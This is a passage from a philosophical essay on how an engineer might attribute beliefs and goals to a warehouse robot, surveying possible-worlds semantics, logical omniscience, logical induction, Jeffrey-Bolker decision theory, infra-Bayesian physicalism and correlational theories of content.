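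Defining worlds and propositions through each other does not tell the worlds apart, although a circular definition did fix Wentworth's −2 and −1. Bricker examines this approach under the name *disappearance theory*. If there is only one world, *w*, there are two propositions, {*w*} and the empty set, and only the first is true at *w*. If a world is the set of propositions true at it, then *w* = {{*w*}}, and substituting this into itself gives brackets within brackets without end. Some versions of set theory allow such sets, but when there is more than one world, every world ends up with exactly the same structure of brackets. In the robot's case, AA would be the set of the eight propositions that have AA as a member, and BB the set of the eight that have BB. If we exchange AA and BB throughout, all the definitions still hold. Bricker concludes that anyone who can tell the resulting sets apart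 has imported the differences from somewhere else, which is the mistake the landlord made about big and small dogs.

Stalnaker's worlds need only properties that the universe could have had, not extra universes or sentences. He sometimes uses only some of these worlds. In *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, Stanley describes how Stalnaker models a conversation with a *context set*, the worlds that a speaker recognises as live options. This is a sensible way to describe people talking, but an engineer who chose the robot's world-states by which ones it treats as live options would be using the robot's beliefs to choose them.

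### A list that someone writes down

Most engineers ignore these disputes and stipulate a list of worlds. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, which gives 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements, but only 5,478 of them can come up in a game. The modeller can use the full list or the shorter one. On the shorter list, "there are five crosses" entails "there are four noughts", because crosses move first and the players alternate, but this entailment fails on the full list. So if a program keeps track only of the crosses, whether it counts as having a belief about the noughts depends on which list the modeller uses.

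A stipulated list, like the labels for a probe, relies on its author's understanding of what each item stands for, and it may contain the wrong distinctions. Suppose the program stores every board in a standard orientation, so that a lone cross in the top left corner and a lone cross in the top right put it in the same state. If the list has separate entries for the two boards, the list's author might say that the program believes one rather than the other. The opposite mistake is to leave out something the program tracks, such as how long its opponent took to move, so that two different states of the program might get the same label.

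### The system's own states

An engineer might try to avoid both mistakes by taking her world-states from the system itself. Suppose the robot's planner has a region of memory with four configurations, *s*₁ to *s*₄, and uses each to represent one complete way things could be. She could use these four as her world-states, and her list would then have exactly as many distinctions as the planner makes.

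However, a set such as {*s*₁, *s*₂} only picks out two configurations of memory. To relate it to the package, the engineer has to match the four configurations with AA, AB, BA and BB, which can be done in 24 ways. The planner's workings narrow these down. Suppose that whenever the planner simulates changing rooms, *s*₁ becomes *s*₂ and vice versa, and *s*₃ becomes *s*₄ and vice versa. Then *s*₁ and *s*₂ must be matched with two world-states that have the package in the same room, which leaves eight ways. Knowing more about how the planner simulates changing rooms won't narrow down the eight, because that simulation works the same way under all of them.

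If the engineer writes "AA" beside *s*₁, she assumes that this configuration represents the package and the robot as both being in A, which is the same kind of claim as the one about *u* that she set out to justify. The circularity comes from using the states of the system under study. She could use the planner's states to describe a *second* robot if she had checked independently what they stood for, and she would be no worse off than if she had written the list herself. For the first robot, she can learn from its own states how many distinctions to draw, but she needs other evidence to say what each one distinguishes.

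### Bricker on reducing one to the other

A theorist who wants to define as much as possible still has to choose whether to define worlds in terms of propositions or propositions in terms of worlds. Bricker sets out five theses under which the two match exactly, so the theorist can define either through the other. Stalnaker had found much the same when he compared his own theory with Adams's. Bricker doesn't think the theorist can discover which definition is correct, because the way people have used the two words doesn't settle whether propositions are sets. In Bricker's view, she has to decide, and she should adopt a definition only if it improves her theory as a whole.

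Bricker argues against defining worlds through propositions. Any two propositions have a conjunction, which is a third proposition, and he finds it mysterious that the existence of two things should guarantee the existence of another. Treating propositions as sets of worlds removes the mystery, because a conjunction is then the intersection of two sets, and any two sets have an intersection. But this explanation works only if worlds aren't themselves defined through propositions. Bricker concedes that it won't persuade anyone who finds possible worlds unintelligible.

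Bricker also argues against the opposite definition, of propositions as sets of worlds. A true mathematical proposition is true at every world, so this definition allows only one true mathematical proposition. If there are many, as Bricker thinks, then a complete theory needs propositions that are not sets of possible worlds, and treating the rest as sets does little to simplify the theory. He concludes, "somewhat tentatively", that both worlds and propositions are basic.

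Bricker individuates propositions by their factual content alone. He distinguishes them from the objects of belief and desire, partly because a belief such as "I am in room B" needs an object that is true relative to a believer as well as a world. An engineer could therefore accept his conclusion and still wonder whether to use propositions or these other objects to describe what her robot thinks.

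### What a proof can teach

If implication is inclusion between sets of worlds, and the axiom of choice is true and so true at every world, then 2 + 2 = 4 implies the axiom of choice. Bricker remarks that a mathematician would not normally agree that it does. As Stanley puts the problem, there is only one mathematical truth, and we all know it because we know that 0 = 0. A theorem prover that spends a week on a difficult conjecture ends with the same set of worlds it started with. The problem extends beyond mathematics, because a believer also believes any proposition whose set includes all the worlds she leaves open. She therefore believes everything that her beliefs entail, which is the problem of *logical omniscience*. Anyone who believed even one impossibility would have to believe everything, because the set of worlds for an impossibility is empty and the empty set is included in every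 other.

Suppose the robot has to open a door and is told that the code is the larger prime factor of 8,051. Since 8,051 is 83 × 97 at every world-state, the proposition that the code is the larger prime factor of 8,051 and the proposition that the code is 97 are the same set of world-states. But the robot has to factor 8,051 before it can type 97, and doing so doesn't change the set of world-states the robot leaves open.

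Stanley reports two reasons Stalnaker gave for keeping coarse contents. The first is that if a belief's content is what the belief indicates about the world, two necessarily equivalent propositions indicate the same fact. The second is that beliefs and desires guide action by distinguishing between alternatives, and how an agent represents an alternative makes no difference to this. The robot at the keypad is a problem for the second reason, because it has already excluded every alternative code and still doesn't know what to type. Stalnaker could answer that a robot with no disposition to type 97 doesn't yet believe that the code is 97. But then it doesn't believe that the code is the larger prime factor of 8,051 either, even though it can display the instruction on its screen. He would therefore need another account of what the robot learned from the instruction.

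### Two names for one package

It would be natural to blame all this on having too few worlds, and to add some in which 8,051 has other factors. Soames (2007), in *Why Propositions Can’t be Sets of Truth-Supporting Circumstances*, restates an argument from the 1980s that is meant to work however finely we divide the circumstances. The argument is a *reductio*, which derives a falsehood from a group of assumptions to show that they can't all be true. There are five:

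- The content of a sentence is the set of circumstances in which it is true. Soames takes this to include two further claims: that a conjunction is true in a circumstance if both its parts are, and that "something is F" is true in a circumstance if some object there is F.
- A report such as "she believes that S" says that she stands in the relation of believing to the content of S.
- Anyone who believes a conjunction believes each part of it.
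- A name contributes to a sentence's content only the thing it names.
- If two sentences have the same grammar, and differ only in parts with the same content, they have the same content. (This excludes sentences with words such as "necessarily" or "believes" in them.)

Soames's example is the planet Venus, which the ancients called "Hesperus" in the evening and "Phosphorus" in the morning without realising they were seeing the same object. They believed that "Hesperus" referred to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" referred to Phosphorus. From this and the five assumptions, Soames derives the false conclusion that they believed the two names referred to the same thing.

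A warehouse example makes the derivation easier to follow. One dispatcher calls a package Castor and another calls it Pollux, but the robot has no record that the two names refer to the same package. It has stored that Castor is in A and that Pollux is fragile. When someone asks whether anything in A is fragile, it replies that it doesn't know.

| Report | Why it follows |
|---|---|
| The robot believes that Castor is in A and Pollux is fragile. | This is what it has stored. |
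| The robot believes that Castor is in A and Castor is fragile. | The two names have the same bearer, so the content is the same. |
| The robot believes that Castor is in A and Castor is fragile and something is both in A and fragile. | The extra clause is true in every circumstance where the rest is, so the set is the same. |
| The robot believes that something is both in A and fragile. | Believing a conjunction involves believing each part. |

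The last line is false, as the robot's reply shows. Nothing in the table requires the circumstances to be possible or complete, so Soames's argument also applies to the partial situations that Jon Barwise and John Perry proposed in the 1980s as a replacement for whole worlds.

Walter Edelberg objected in 1994 that the conclusion doesn't follow logically from the premises. Logical consequence has to hold under every interpretation of the words, and we could interpret "Castor" and "Pollux" as names of two different packages. If the theory also allows impossible circumstances, there can be one in which those two packages are identical. In that circumstance, it could be true that Castor is Pollux and that the robot believes the first line of the table, but false that it believes the last. Soames agrees with all of this, but his target was a theory of what sentences actually mean, and such a theory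 has to assign both names their actual bearer. The second line then has the same content as the first.

Soames gives up the first assumption and takes contents to be structured propositions. Speaks (2009), in *A note on impossible worlds semantics*, points out that one can instead block the argument by denying the fourth assumption, about names. This requires denying both that a name contributes only its bearer and that two terms could ever pick out the same object at every world the theory uses, including the impossible ones. Stern (2025), in *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing*, starts from the argument and offers a contextualist account of belief reports that keeps possible worlds.

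Most of the assumptions are about reporting beliefs in English, so the engineer has another option. To say what the robot thinks, she only has to find a set of world-states that fits what it does, and she can do that without using the dispatchers' names.

### Beliefs about words, and beliefs kept apart

One principle in Stalnaker's 1978 paper "Assertion" is that an assertion should be true in some but not all of the worlds that the people talking have left open. If someone announces that Castor is Pollux, the proposition her sentence strictly expresses is true at every world, so it breaks the principle. Stalnaker thinks we instead take her to be conveying that the actual world is one where the sentence, *as people use it there*, is true. Her announcement then rules out the open worlds where the dispatchers gave the two names to different packages, because the sentence as used there would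 be false.

The robot's stored information can have the same sort of content. It allows only world-states where whatever is named "Castor" is in room A and whatever is named "Pollux" is fragile. Some of these world-states contain two packages and have nothing fragile in room A, as the robot's cautious reply would lead us to expect. This description seems right, and it uses only possible worlds.

It does assume that names have bearers at each world-state. If bearing a name means having a sticker with that name on it, we can check for stickers without any theory of meaning. But if "Castor" is an address in the robot's memory, the engineer has to say what would make that address stand for one package rather than another. Stalnaker intends causal connections to determine this. If they can, there is no circle, but sets of world-states can't determine it for her.

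The same treatment works less well for the door. We might say that the robot doesn't yet know whether the sentence "97 is the larger prime factor of 8,051" is true. But suppose its makers have given it the rules for reading numerals and the definition of a prime factor. Those rules, together with the facts of arithmetic, which hold at every world-state, make the sentence true. If the robot believes the rules and everything its beliefs entail, it also believes that the sentence is true.

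To deal with this, Stalnaker allows a believer to have several separate belief states. Each is a set of worlds with its own consequences, but the believer may never have put them together. In this *fragmented* picture, reasoning is combining what one believes in different fragments. A robot whose navigation program records that Castor is in A, and whose gripper program records that Castor is fragile, might well pick the package up roughly. This could happen even if the robot used only one name for the package, so a difference in names wouldn't explain it. Fragments introduce neither sentences nor unexplained propositions. The engineer identifies the fragments by finding out which programs use which records.

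A fragment still includes everything that follows logically from its contents. To describe the robot at the keypad, the engineer therefore has to split its rules for arithmetical notation between fragments so that no single fragment settles the question. If the robot stores all its rules in one place and just hasn't had time to apply them, this split corresponds to nothing in its design. Stalnaker has discussed deduction and mathematics at length, but Stanley, who sets these problems aside for most of his paper, says he remains unconvinced.

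### Impossible worlds

Adding impossible worlds lets a theorist say directly that the robot hasn't ruled out a world where the larger prime factor of 8,051 is 101. She then has to decide which impossible worlds to add. Speaks considers adding only worlds that we can't rule out *a priori*, meaning by thought alone. Arithmetic is a priori, so "2 + 2 = 4" and "arithmetic is incomplete" would still be the same proposition.

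A bolder choice is to add every world that isn't *obviously* non-actual, but Speaks finds a difficulty here too. Suppose it is obvious that if *p* then *q*, and obvious that if *q* then *r*, but not obvious that if *p* then *r*. The first two conditionals are true at every world on the list, but the third must be false at one of them. At that world *p* is true and *r* is false. If *q* is true there, the second conditional is false, and if *q* is false, the first one is. So there can be no such world. Speaks suspects that any standard weaker than a priori possibility will have the same difficulty, though he says he isn't sure.

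Jago responds by allowing impossible worlds. He argues that people's beliefs can fail to respect any rule of inference, so a theory that describes beliefs with worlds needs worlds that don't respect any either. He takes these worlds to be arbitrary sets of sentences. They can't be universes like Lewis's, since one of them would have to contain a hedgehog that was spiky all over and also not spiky. They can't be like pictures either, because a picture of a fat man is already a picture of a man, and Jago needs a world that represents a conjunction without representing its parts. Only something like a language makes such fine distinctions. For example, the three sentences *P*, *Q* and "*P* and *Q*" form eight sets. Four of them contain the conjunction exactly when they contain both parts. The other four are impossible worlds, including one that contains only the conjunction.

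In *Structures and circumstances*, Ripley (2012) argues that circumstances, properly spelled out, handle these distinctions better than structured propositions do. But if every set of sentences counts as a world, then the content of a sentence is the set of all the worlds that contain it, and no other sentence has the same content. An engineer would therefore learn nothing more from that set than from the sentence itself. Bricker, considering impossible worlds for a different purpose, thought we could understand them only through inconsistent sets of propositions or something similar, so he refused to use them to explain how propositions work.

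The sentences also need a meaning. Jago recommends a language in which things are their own names, so nobody has to assign the words a meaning. The words of the sentence that means the package is in room A are the package itself, the relation of being in, and the room itself. Jago accepts that such sentences are very similar to the ordered lists that some philosophers use as propositions, and he concludes that the two accounts of how propositions represent are not really distinct.

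This language doesn't suit the warehouse, though. There is one package, so it has one name, and "Castor is fragile" and "Pollux is fragile" are the same sentence. The theory can avoid the last line of the table by including a world where the package is in A and fragile but nothing is both. But that would attribute to the robot a failure to see that if this package is in A and fragile, then something is both. The robot may make that inference whenever both facts come to it under one name. To describe its mistake correctly, the world-building language needs two words for the package, one for each of the robot's records. The engineer must then explain how each word gets its meaning.

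### Prices on sentences

Probability theory has the same problem. If a system's credences attach to sets of worlds, every theorem gets a credence of 1, so the system can't be 60 per cent confident in a conjecture it is trying to prove. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, attaches credences to sentences instead and sets a standard for doing this well with limited computing power.

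Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share pays 1 if its sentence is true, and each day an algorithm posts prices between 0 and 1, which serve as its credences. A separate program proves a few more theorems every day. The traders are programs that buy and sell at the posted prices, and the time each takes to compute its trades for day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n. To value a trader's shares before the truth of every sentence is known, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of assigning true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, on these valuations, its losses never exceed some fixed amount while its gains can grow without limit. An algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it.

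Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this standard and prove many results about any algorithm that does. If a fast program can generate an endless series of theorems, their prices approach 1 as the series goes on, even if the proofs take far longer to appear, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy the underpriced shares and wait for them to pay out. A robot of this kind could price "97 is the larger prime factor of 8,051" at 0.3 and later raise the price to nearly 1, which gives the engineer a change to record. But the standard concerns only the long run, so an algorithm that meets it can set an unreasonable price for any particular sentence on any particular day. Their algorithm is also much too slow to use, so it shows that a coherent standard for bounded reasoners exists but doesn't provide a practical design for one.

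The assignments of true and false are worlds built out of sentences, like Jeffrey's novels, and many of them are impossible. Some assignments make a theorem false until it has been proved or follows, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", from theorems already proved. Speaks's difficulty doesn't arise, because every assignment obeys those rules. Once "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*" have been proved, every remaining assignment makes "if *p* then *r*" true. The algorithm may still price "if *p* then *r*" too low that day, so its ignorance shows up in its prices rather than in a world that breaks the rules.

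None of this requires the sentences to mean anything, because the algorithm and the traders respond only to the shapes of sentences and to the list of theorems. The axioms and rules of proof may largely explain why a sentence of arithmetic is about numbers, but they don't do the same for "The package is in A." An engineer could add the robot's observations to the list of theorems, but she would have to choose which string of symbols to add when the camera shows the package in room A. If she swapped the rooms in everything she added, as one of the engineers did in her labels for *u* and *v*, the prices would change in the same way, with the names exchanged.

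## Defining beliefs and goals on events instead of worlds

An engineer who is unhappy with every way of listing world-states could try to do without the list. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, recommends this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He keeps probabilities and expected utilities but attaches them to events that needn't be sets of worlds.

### Utility as a function of physical worlds

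Demski argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*, which he builds from assumptions he thinks many people make. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, such as the positions and momentums of all its particles, and a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to each world. The function must also be *computable*, meaning that some program can take the basic facts about a world, calculate its utility to any requested accuracy, and then stop.

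If the robot's utility is a function of particles, the function has to identify which particles make up the package. Demski likewise argues that if an agent cares about beauty and consciousness, such a utility function must contain a detector for each. He would rather start from the agent's point of view, where tables and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from what it senses.

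Computability also rules out some goals that are easy to state. Suppose an agent can press a button on any day, forever. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day it presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program can read the string until it finds a 1 and then output 10. But if there is no 1, the program can never output −10, because a later digit could still be a 1. Any program that stops has read only finitely many digits, so a computable utility function can't depend on all of an endless string.

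A defender of reductive utility might be glad to exclude this goal. The example comes from the procrastination paradox, in which an agent is always content to wait one more day and so never presses the button. Demski thinks that anyone who finds the goal legitimate has a reason to give up reductive utility.

### Events without worlds

Demski's alternative is a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in the 1960s. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms, which he discusses in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The theory starts with a collection of events, such as the package being in A. For any two events, the collection also contains the event that at least one of them happens, and for any single event, the event that it doesn't happen. Mathematicians call such a collection a *Boolean algebra*. Its events obey the same laws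 of "and", "or" and "not" as sets of worlds do, but they needn't be sets of anything.

A world would be an event so specific that it settled whether every other event occurs. Bolker's axioms exclude such events by requiring the algebra to be *atomless*, meaning that every event except the impossible one contains a more specific event that is also possible. The robot's sixteen propositions don't meet this requirement, because none of the possible ones is more specific than {AB}. To meet it, we would have to divide {AB} according to whether the package is sealed, then keep dividing each part without end.

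The theory is compatible with worlds, however, and its mathematics is the same whether or not events are made of them. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, treats events as sets of possible worlds, noting only that the algebra can't contain a set with just one world in it.

Every possible event has a probability P and a desirability U. If E and F can't both happen, then

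U(E or F) = [P(E)U(E) + P(F)U(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)].

The desirability of an event is therefore the average desirability of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the package being in A and sealed, which has desirability 1, and probability 0.2 to the package being in A and torn open, which has desirability −1. The event that the package is in A then has probability 0.8 and desirability (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1))/0.8 = 0.5.

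A theorist who starts from worlds would calculate this number from the utilities of individual worlds. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory has no most specific events to start from. The desirability of a sealed package is itself an average of the desirabilities of more specific events, including some in which the contents are broken. As Broome points out, no event in this theory has a value independent of the agent's beliefs about what might come with it.

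This helps with the button, because the agent only needs a probability that it will ever press. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 for never pressing, 1/4 for pressing on the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to −3⅓. After two days they are 1/5 and −6. These sums are easy, even though no program could compute the utility of a whole history. (Demski adds that this agent would press at once, since pressing is worth 10.)

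Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, reviewed Demski's essay and doubts that the sums are usually so easy. Suppose someone chooses a computer program by tossing coins, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of a press on any given day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, and no program can compute that to arbitrary accuracy. Kosoy also isn't convinced that we need uncomputable utility functions.

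### What the axioms require

Bolker's axioms are about an agent's preferences between events. The agent must be able to compare any two possible events, its comparisons must be transitive, and its preferences must be continuous in a technical sense. The *averaging* axiom applies to any two events E and F that can't both happen. If the agent prefers E to F, it must rank "E or F" below E and above F. If it is indifferent between E and F, it must also be indifferent between each of them and "E or F".

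The last axiom, *impartiality*, relies on a test of whether two events are equally probable. Suppose E and F both have desirability 0, and a third event G has probability 0.2 and desirability 1. No two of the three can happen together. If E has probability 0.2, then "E or G" has desirability 0.5. If F has probability 0.3, then "F or G" has desirability only 0.4, because F is more probable than E and so gets more weight in the average. So if the agent is indifferent between "E or G" and "F or G", E and F must be equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer whichever third event we use, as long as the agent isn't indifferent between it and E. Broome admits that this justification is unsatisfactory, since it uses the averaging formula, which the axioms are supposed to help prove. He thinks the corresponding axiom in Leonard Savage's better-known theory has the same fault.

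Bolker proved that if preferences satisfy these axioms, some P and U obey the averaging formula and rank events in the same order as the agent does. (His proof also assumes that the algebra contains the disjunction of any collection of mutually exclusive events, even an infinite one.)

An event's desirability is closer to how welcome the news of it would be than to whether an agent should bring it about. In Broome's example, you and a twin who thinks like you each choose to act nice or nasty. You get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If you differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets 0. If your twin will match your choice with probability 0.9, acting nice has desirability 4.5 and acting nasty has 1.6. But your choice has no effect on hers, and whatever she does, you get more by being nasty. Broome grants that this may be a good objection to the theory as a guide to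 decisions, but he thinks it doesn't harm it as an account of value. An engineer therefore can't tell from a robot's choices which events it finds more desirable without also knowing how it chooses.

### The same preferences with different beliefs

Even if she knew all the robot's preferences between events, they might fit more than one set of probabilities. To state Bolker's result about this, let V(E) be P(E) times U(E), and let T be the event that is certain to happen. A second pair, P′ and V′, represents the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

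V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP,

and three conditions hold. First, ad − bc is greater than 0, which keeps the events in the same order. Second, cV(T) + d = 1, so that the certain event still has probability 1. Third, cV(E) + dP(E) is greater than 0 for every possible event E, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. The new desirabilities are U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d). In more familiar versions of decision theory, c is always 0 and d is always 1, so the utilities can change their scale and zero point but the probabilities can't change at all.

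Let E be the event that the robot is where the package is. Suppose E and its negation each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1. Then V(E) is 0.5, V(not E) is −0.5, and V(T) is 0. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1, the new probability of E is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and that of its negation is −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25. V stays the same, so the new desirabilities are 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and −0.5/0.25 = −2. The last row of the table uses c = −1/2 instead.

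| c | P(E) | P(not E) | U(E) | U(not E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2/3 | −2 |
| −1/2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | −2/3 |

The first two conditions hold in every row, since ad − bc is 1 and V(T) is 0. The third applies to every event in the algebra, including the more specific ones. For the second row, it requires every event's original desirability to be above −2, and for the third row, it requires every one to be below 2. If they all lie between −2 and 2, all three rows represent the same preferences. The engineer then can't tell whether the robot thinks it is as likely to be with its package as not, three times as likely, or a third as likely.

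If two probability functions on an infinite domain differ, they must disagree about which of some pair of events is more probable. This follows from a theorem cited by Steele and Stefánsson (2020) in *Notes to Decision Theory*, which states that two such functions are identical if they rank all events in the same order of probability.

Bolker and Jeffrey traced this looseness to the kind of preferences their theory uses. In Savage's theory, agents must also rank gambles they may think impossible, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, events keep the probabilities the agent actually gives them, so there are fewer preferences from which to work out the agent's probabilities and utilities.

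The probabilities become unique if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because the third condition then forces c to be 0. Broome says it isn't clear what preferences have to be like for this to happen. The discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a defence of the theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about, mentions another remedy, using the agent's judgements about which events are more probable as additional data. But these judgements are among the beliefs the engineer was trying to discover.

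### Caring about computations

Kosoy agrees with Demski that utility shouldn't be a function of the universe's microscopic state. An agent with such a utility function would have to redefine its goals whenever it learned better physics, a problem researchers call an *ontological crisis*. But she thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers at best a hint of a solution. It doesn't specify the language for expressing events or how observations change their desirability, and nobody has proved that an agent built this way would do well. Demski hopes logical induction will fill these gaps, but Kosoy says he hasn't shown that it can.

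She also denies that solving the problem requires giving up utility functions. Kosoy and Appel set out her alternative in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An *infra-Bayesian* agent can use a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and judge each course of action by its worst expected result over the set. *Physicalism* here means treating the agent as part of the physical universe, with no fixed boundary between it and its environment.

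Each of the agent's hypotheses describes the physical universe and what various programs output. Because different hypotheses may describe the universe in different terms, such as rooms and packages or quantum fields, the agent's utility depends only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. The list of programs is the same in every hypothesis, so the agent can learn new physics without redefining its goals.

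Kosoy and Appel therefore have to define what it means for the universe to run a program, which they do with a mathematical operation called the *bridge transform*. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose the robot factors 8,051 and types the larger factor into the keypad. It would type 97 if the program's output were 97, and 101 if the output were 101, so the universe runs the program. If the world would look the same either way, we have no reason to think that the universe runs the program.

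In an intermediate case, the robot's finger is unreliable and types the program's answer with probability 0.8 and the other number with probability 0.2. The two probability distributions over what it types then overlap by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the agent starts with no idea of the program's output, then under the theory the probability that the universe doesn't run the program is at most 0.4.

These hypotheses have to allow for mathematically impossible outputs, such as 101 in this example. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that the theory uses a set of "computational universes". Each universe assigns results to all the relevant computations, and most universes get some of them wrong. So the theory keeps worlds as well as utility functions, and many of its worlds are impossible.

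The agent uses the same test to find itself in the universe. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), Kosoy imagines an agent asking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent knows its own source code, which takes observations as input and gives actions as output. It compares what the universe would be like if the code responded to a red room by raising the left hand and if it raised the right. If the two differ under the hypothesis, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

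An agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined. It wants the universe to run the computations that make up a version of this model with plenty of paperclips. Similarly, we could give the robot a program that models two rooms, a package and a robot, and the goal that the universe run a version in which the package and the robot are in the same room. It wouldn't matter if the robot later discovered that rooms are made of atoms. But Kosoy told Filan that an agent of this kind values a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself. The robot might therefore be satisfied with a simulated delivery even if the real package hadn't been delivered.

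### The cost of never being sure that a program isn't running

With the bridge transform, an agent can be certain that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal more programs. Kosoy's example is that there might be something smaller than quantum fields that encodes many suffering people. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, so it assumes that a program it dislikes will run no matter what the agent does, and its dislike doesn't affect its choices. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never makes things worse for the agent, which they call the *monotonicity principle*.

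Filan illustrated the difficulty with two programs, one a happy man and the other someone who wishes not to exist. The agent can't want the first to run and the second not to. A selfish agent has to treat its own death as the worst possible outcome, and can never treat extra copies of itself as bad. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can imagine worlds that seem worse than nothing. They think an AI system that followed the principle would usually still do nearly what its user wanted. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but they say it would only face that choice if something had already gone terribly wrong. They also say they may have overlooked problems.

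*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes the bridge transform so that it starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows. An agent can then prefer that a program not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change, but worried that a more detailed description of the universe would no longer simply reduce the agent's uncertainty, and that the agent would therefore learn less well. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism with some reasonable further assumptions, so physicalism isn't its source.

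### What makes an event about the package

The Jeffrey-Bolker theory avoids one of the circles that threatened possible worlds. It doesn't define events in terms of worlds or truth-values, so it doesn't have to explain either of them first. Anyone who wants worlds can build them from sets of events, as Adams built his from propositions. Adams had to leave "can all be true together" undefined, but here it can mean that no finite number of events in the set have the impossible event as their conjunction. However, the theory has to take events themselves as primitive.

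The engineer also needs to know which events to put in the robot's algebra. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes including every proposition the agent can meaningfully entertain, even those about its own actions, and leaving out whatever the agent considers impossible. This is sensible if we already know what the agent can think about, but for the engineer it has the same fault as choosing world-states by the robot's live options, because it relies on the contents of the robot's thoughts.

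Suppose instead that she finds a few hundred internal labels, *e*₁, *e*₂, …, each with two stored numbers that behave like a probability and a desirability. From the numbers and the robot's processing, she works out which labels act as negations or disjunctions of others. If she swaps the two rooms in the meanings she gives the labels, the numbers and logical relations still fit, as they did with *u* and *v*. Bolker's theorem can't help her choose between the two interpretations, because it starts from preferences between events, and a preference for the package being in A already has content. Replacing worlds with events has therefore moved the circularity into the meaning of the events.

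Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes more progress, because its test for whether a program is running depends on how the physical world would differ, not on what anyone takes the program to mean. But the test applies to a hypothesis, which is a belief about physics and programs together. Kosoy and Appel notice that if a hypothesis includes a fact about a program's output, the bridge transform counts that fact as physically present. They ask whether this makes it subjective which programs the universe runs. They suggest that rational agents might be able to agree, but leave the question open.

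The engineer can avoid attributing beliefs to the robot here by using her own hypothesis about its circuits. She might use it to establish that the robot runs a program with one variable for the package's room and another for the robot's room. She still has to look at how the robot's camera and wheels connect the program to the rooms to find out which value stands for which room.

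## Fixing what a state is about by correlation and function

An engineer can rule out one set of labels by watching the robot's camera at work. The sets of world-states and the robot's walks didn't determine whether *u* being on should have the label {AA, AB} or, with the rooms swapped, {BA, BB}. But if *u* is mostly on when the package is in A and mostly off when it is in B, only the first label fits. Philosophers and computer scientists have built theories of content on this kind of dependence, but they disagree about how reliable it has to be and which situations to count.

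### How reliable is reliable enough?

Suppose the package is equally often in A and in B, and *u* comes on in 90 per cent of the A cases and 5 per cent of the B cases. In 1,000 cases, *u* is on 450 times with the package in A and 25 times with it in B. So when *u* is on, the package is in A 450 times out of 475, or about 95 per cent of the time.

The philosopher Fred Dretske set a stricter standard in the early 1980s. On his definition, a signal carries the information that the package is in A only if the probability that it is there, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. Those 25 cases are enough to stop *u* from carrying this information. (The definition also mentions what the receiver knows, so anyone who uses it to explain knowledge has to begin with a receiver that knows nothing.)

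If we lower the standard to 90 per cent, contents no longer combine as sets do. Suppose *v* is as reliable about the robot being in B as *u* is about the package being in A, and their errors are independent. When both are on, each proposition has a probability of about 0.947, which meets the standard, but their conjunction has a probability of about 0.897, which does not. The two units would therefore indicate {AA, AB} and {AB, BB} but not the intersection, {AB}.

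The figure of 95 per cent also depends on where packages usually go. If only one package in twenty goes to A, then in 1,000 cases *u* is on 45 times with the package in A and between 47 and 48 times with it in B. When *u* is on, the package is now slightly less likely to be in A than in B, even though the unit and camera are the same. So the engineer has to decide which cases to count. She can't use the robot's own credences to decide, because those are among the things she wants to find out.

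Correlation is also symmetric. If the package is in A, the probability that *u* is on rises from 47.5 to 90 per cent, but nobody thinks the package is about *u*.

### Stalnaker's optimal conditions

Stalnaker's account of belief in *Inquiry* deals with the last problem by bringing in causes. In the passage that Stanley quotes, belief is a form of *indication*. Someone believes that *p* if she is in a state that meets two requirements. Under optimal conditions, she would be in it only if *p*, and she would be in it because *p*, or because of something that entails *p*. In the same way, the rings of a tree indicate its age under the right conditions. The package's position helps to explain why *u* is on, whereas *u* doesn't explain why the package is in A, so the indication runs only one way. (Stalnaker says separately what makes the state a belief, through its role in action.)

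Let C stand for the optimal conditions. A state that indicates that the package is in A also indicates anything this entails, such as that the package is in A or the robot is in B. It is therefore convenient to take the strongest proposition as the content. Leaving the causal requirement aside, we can write

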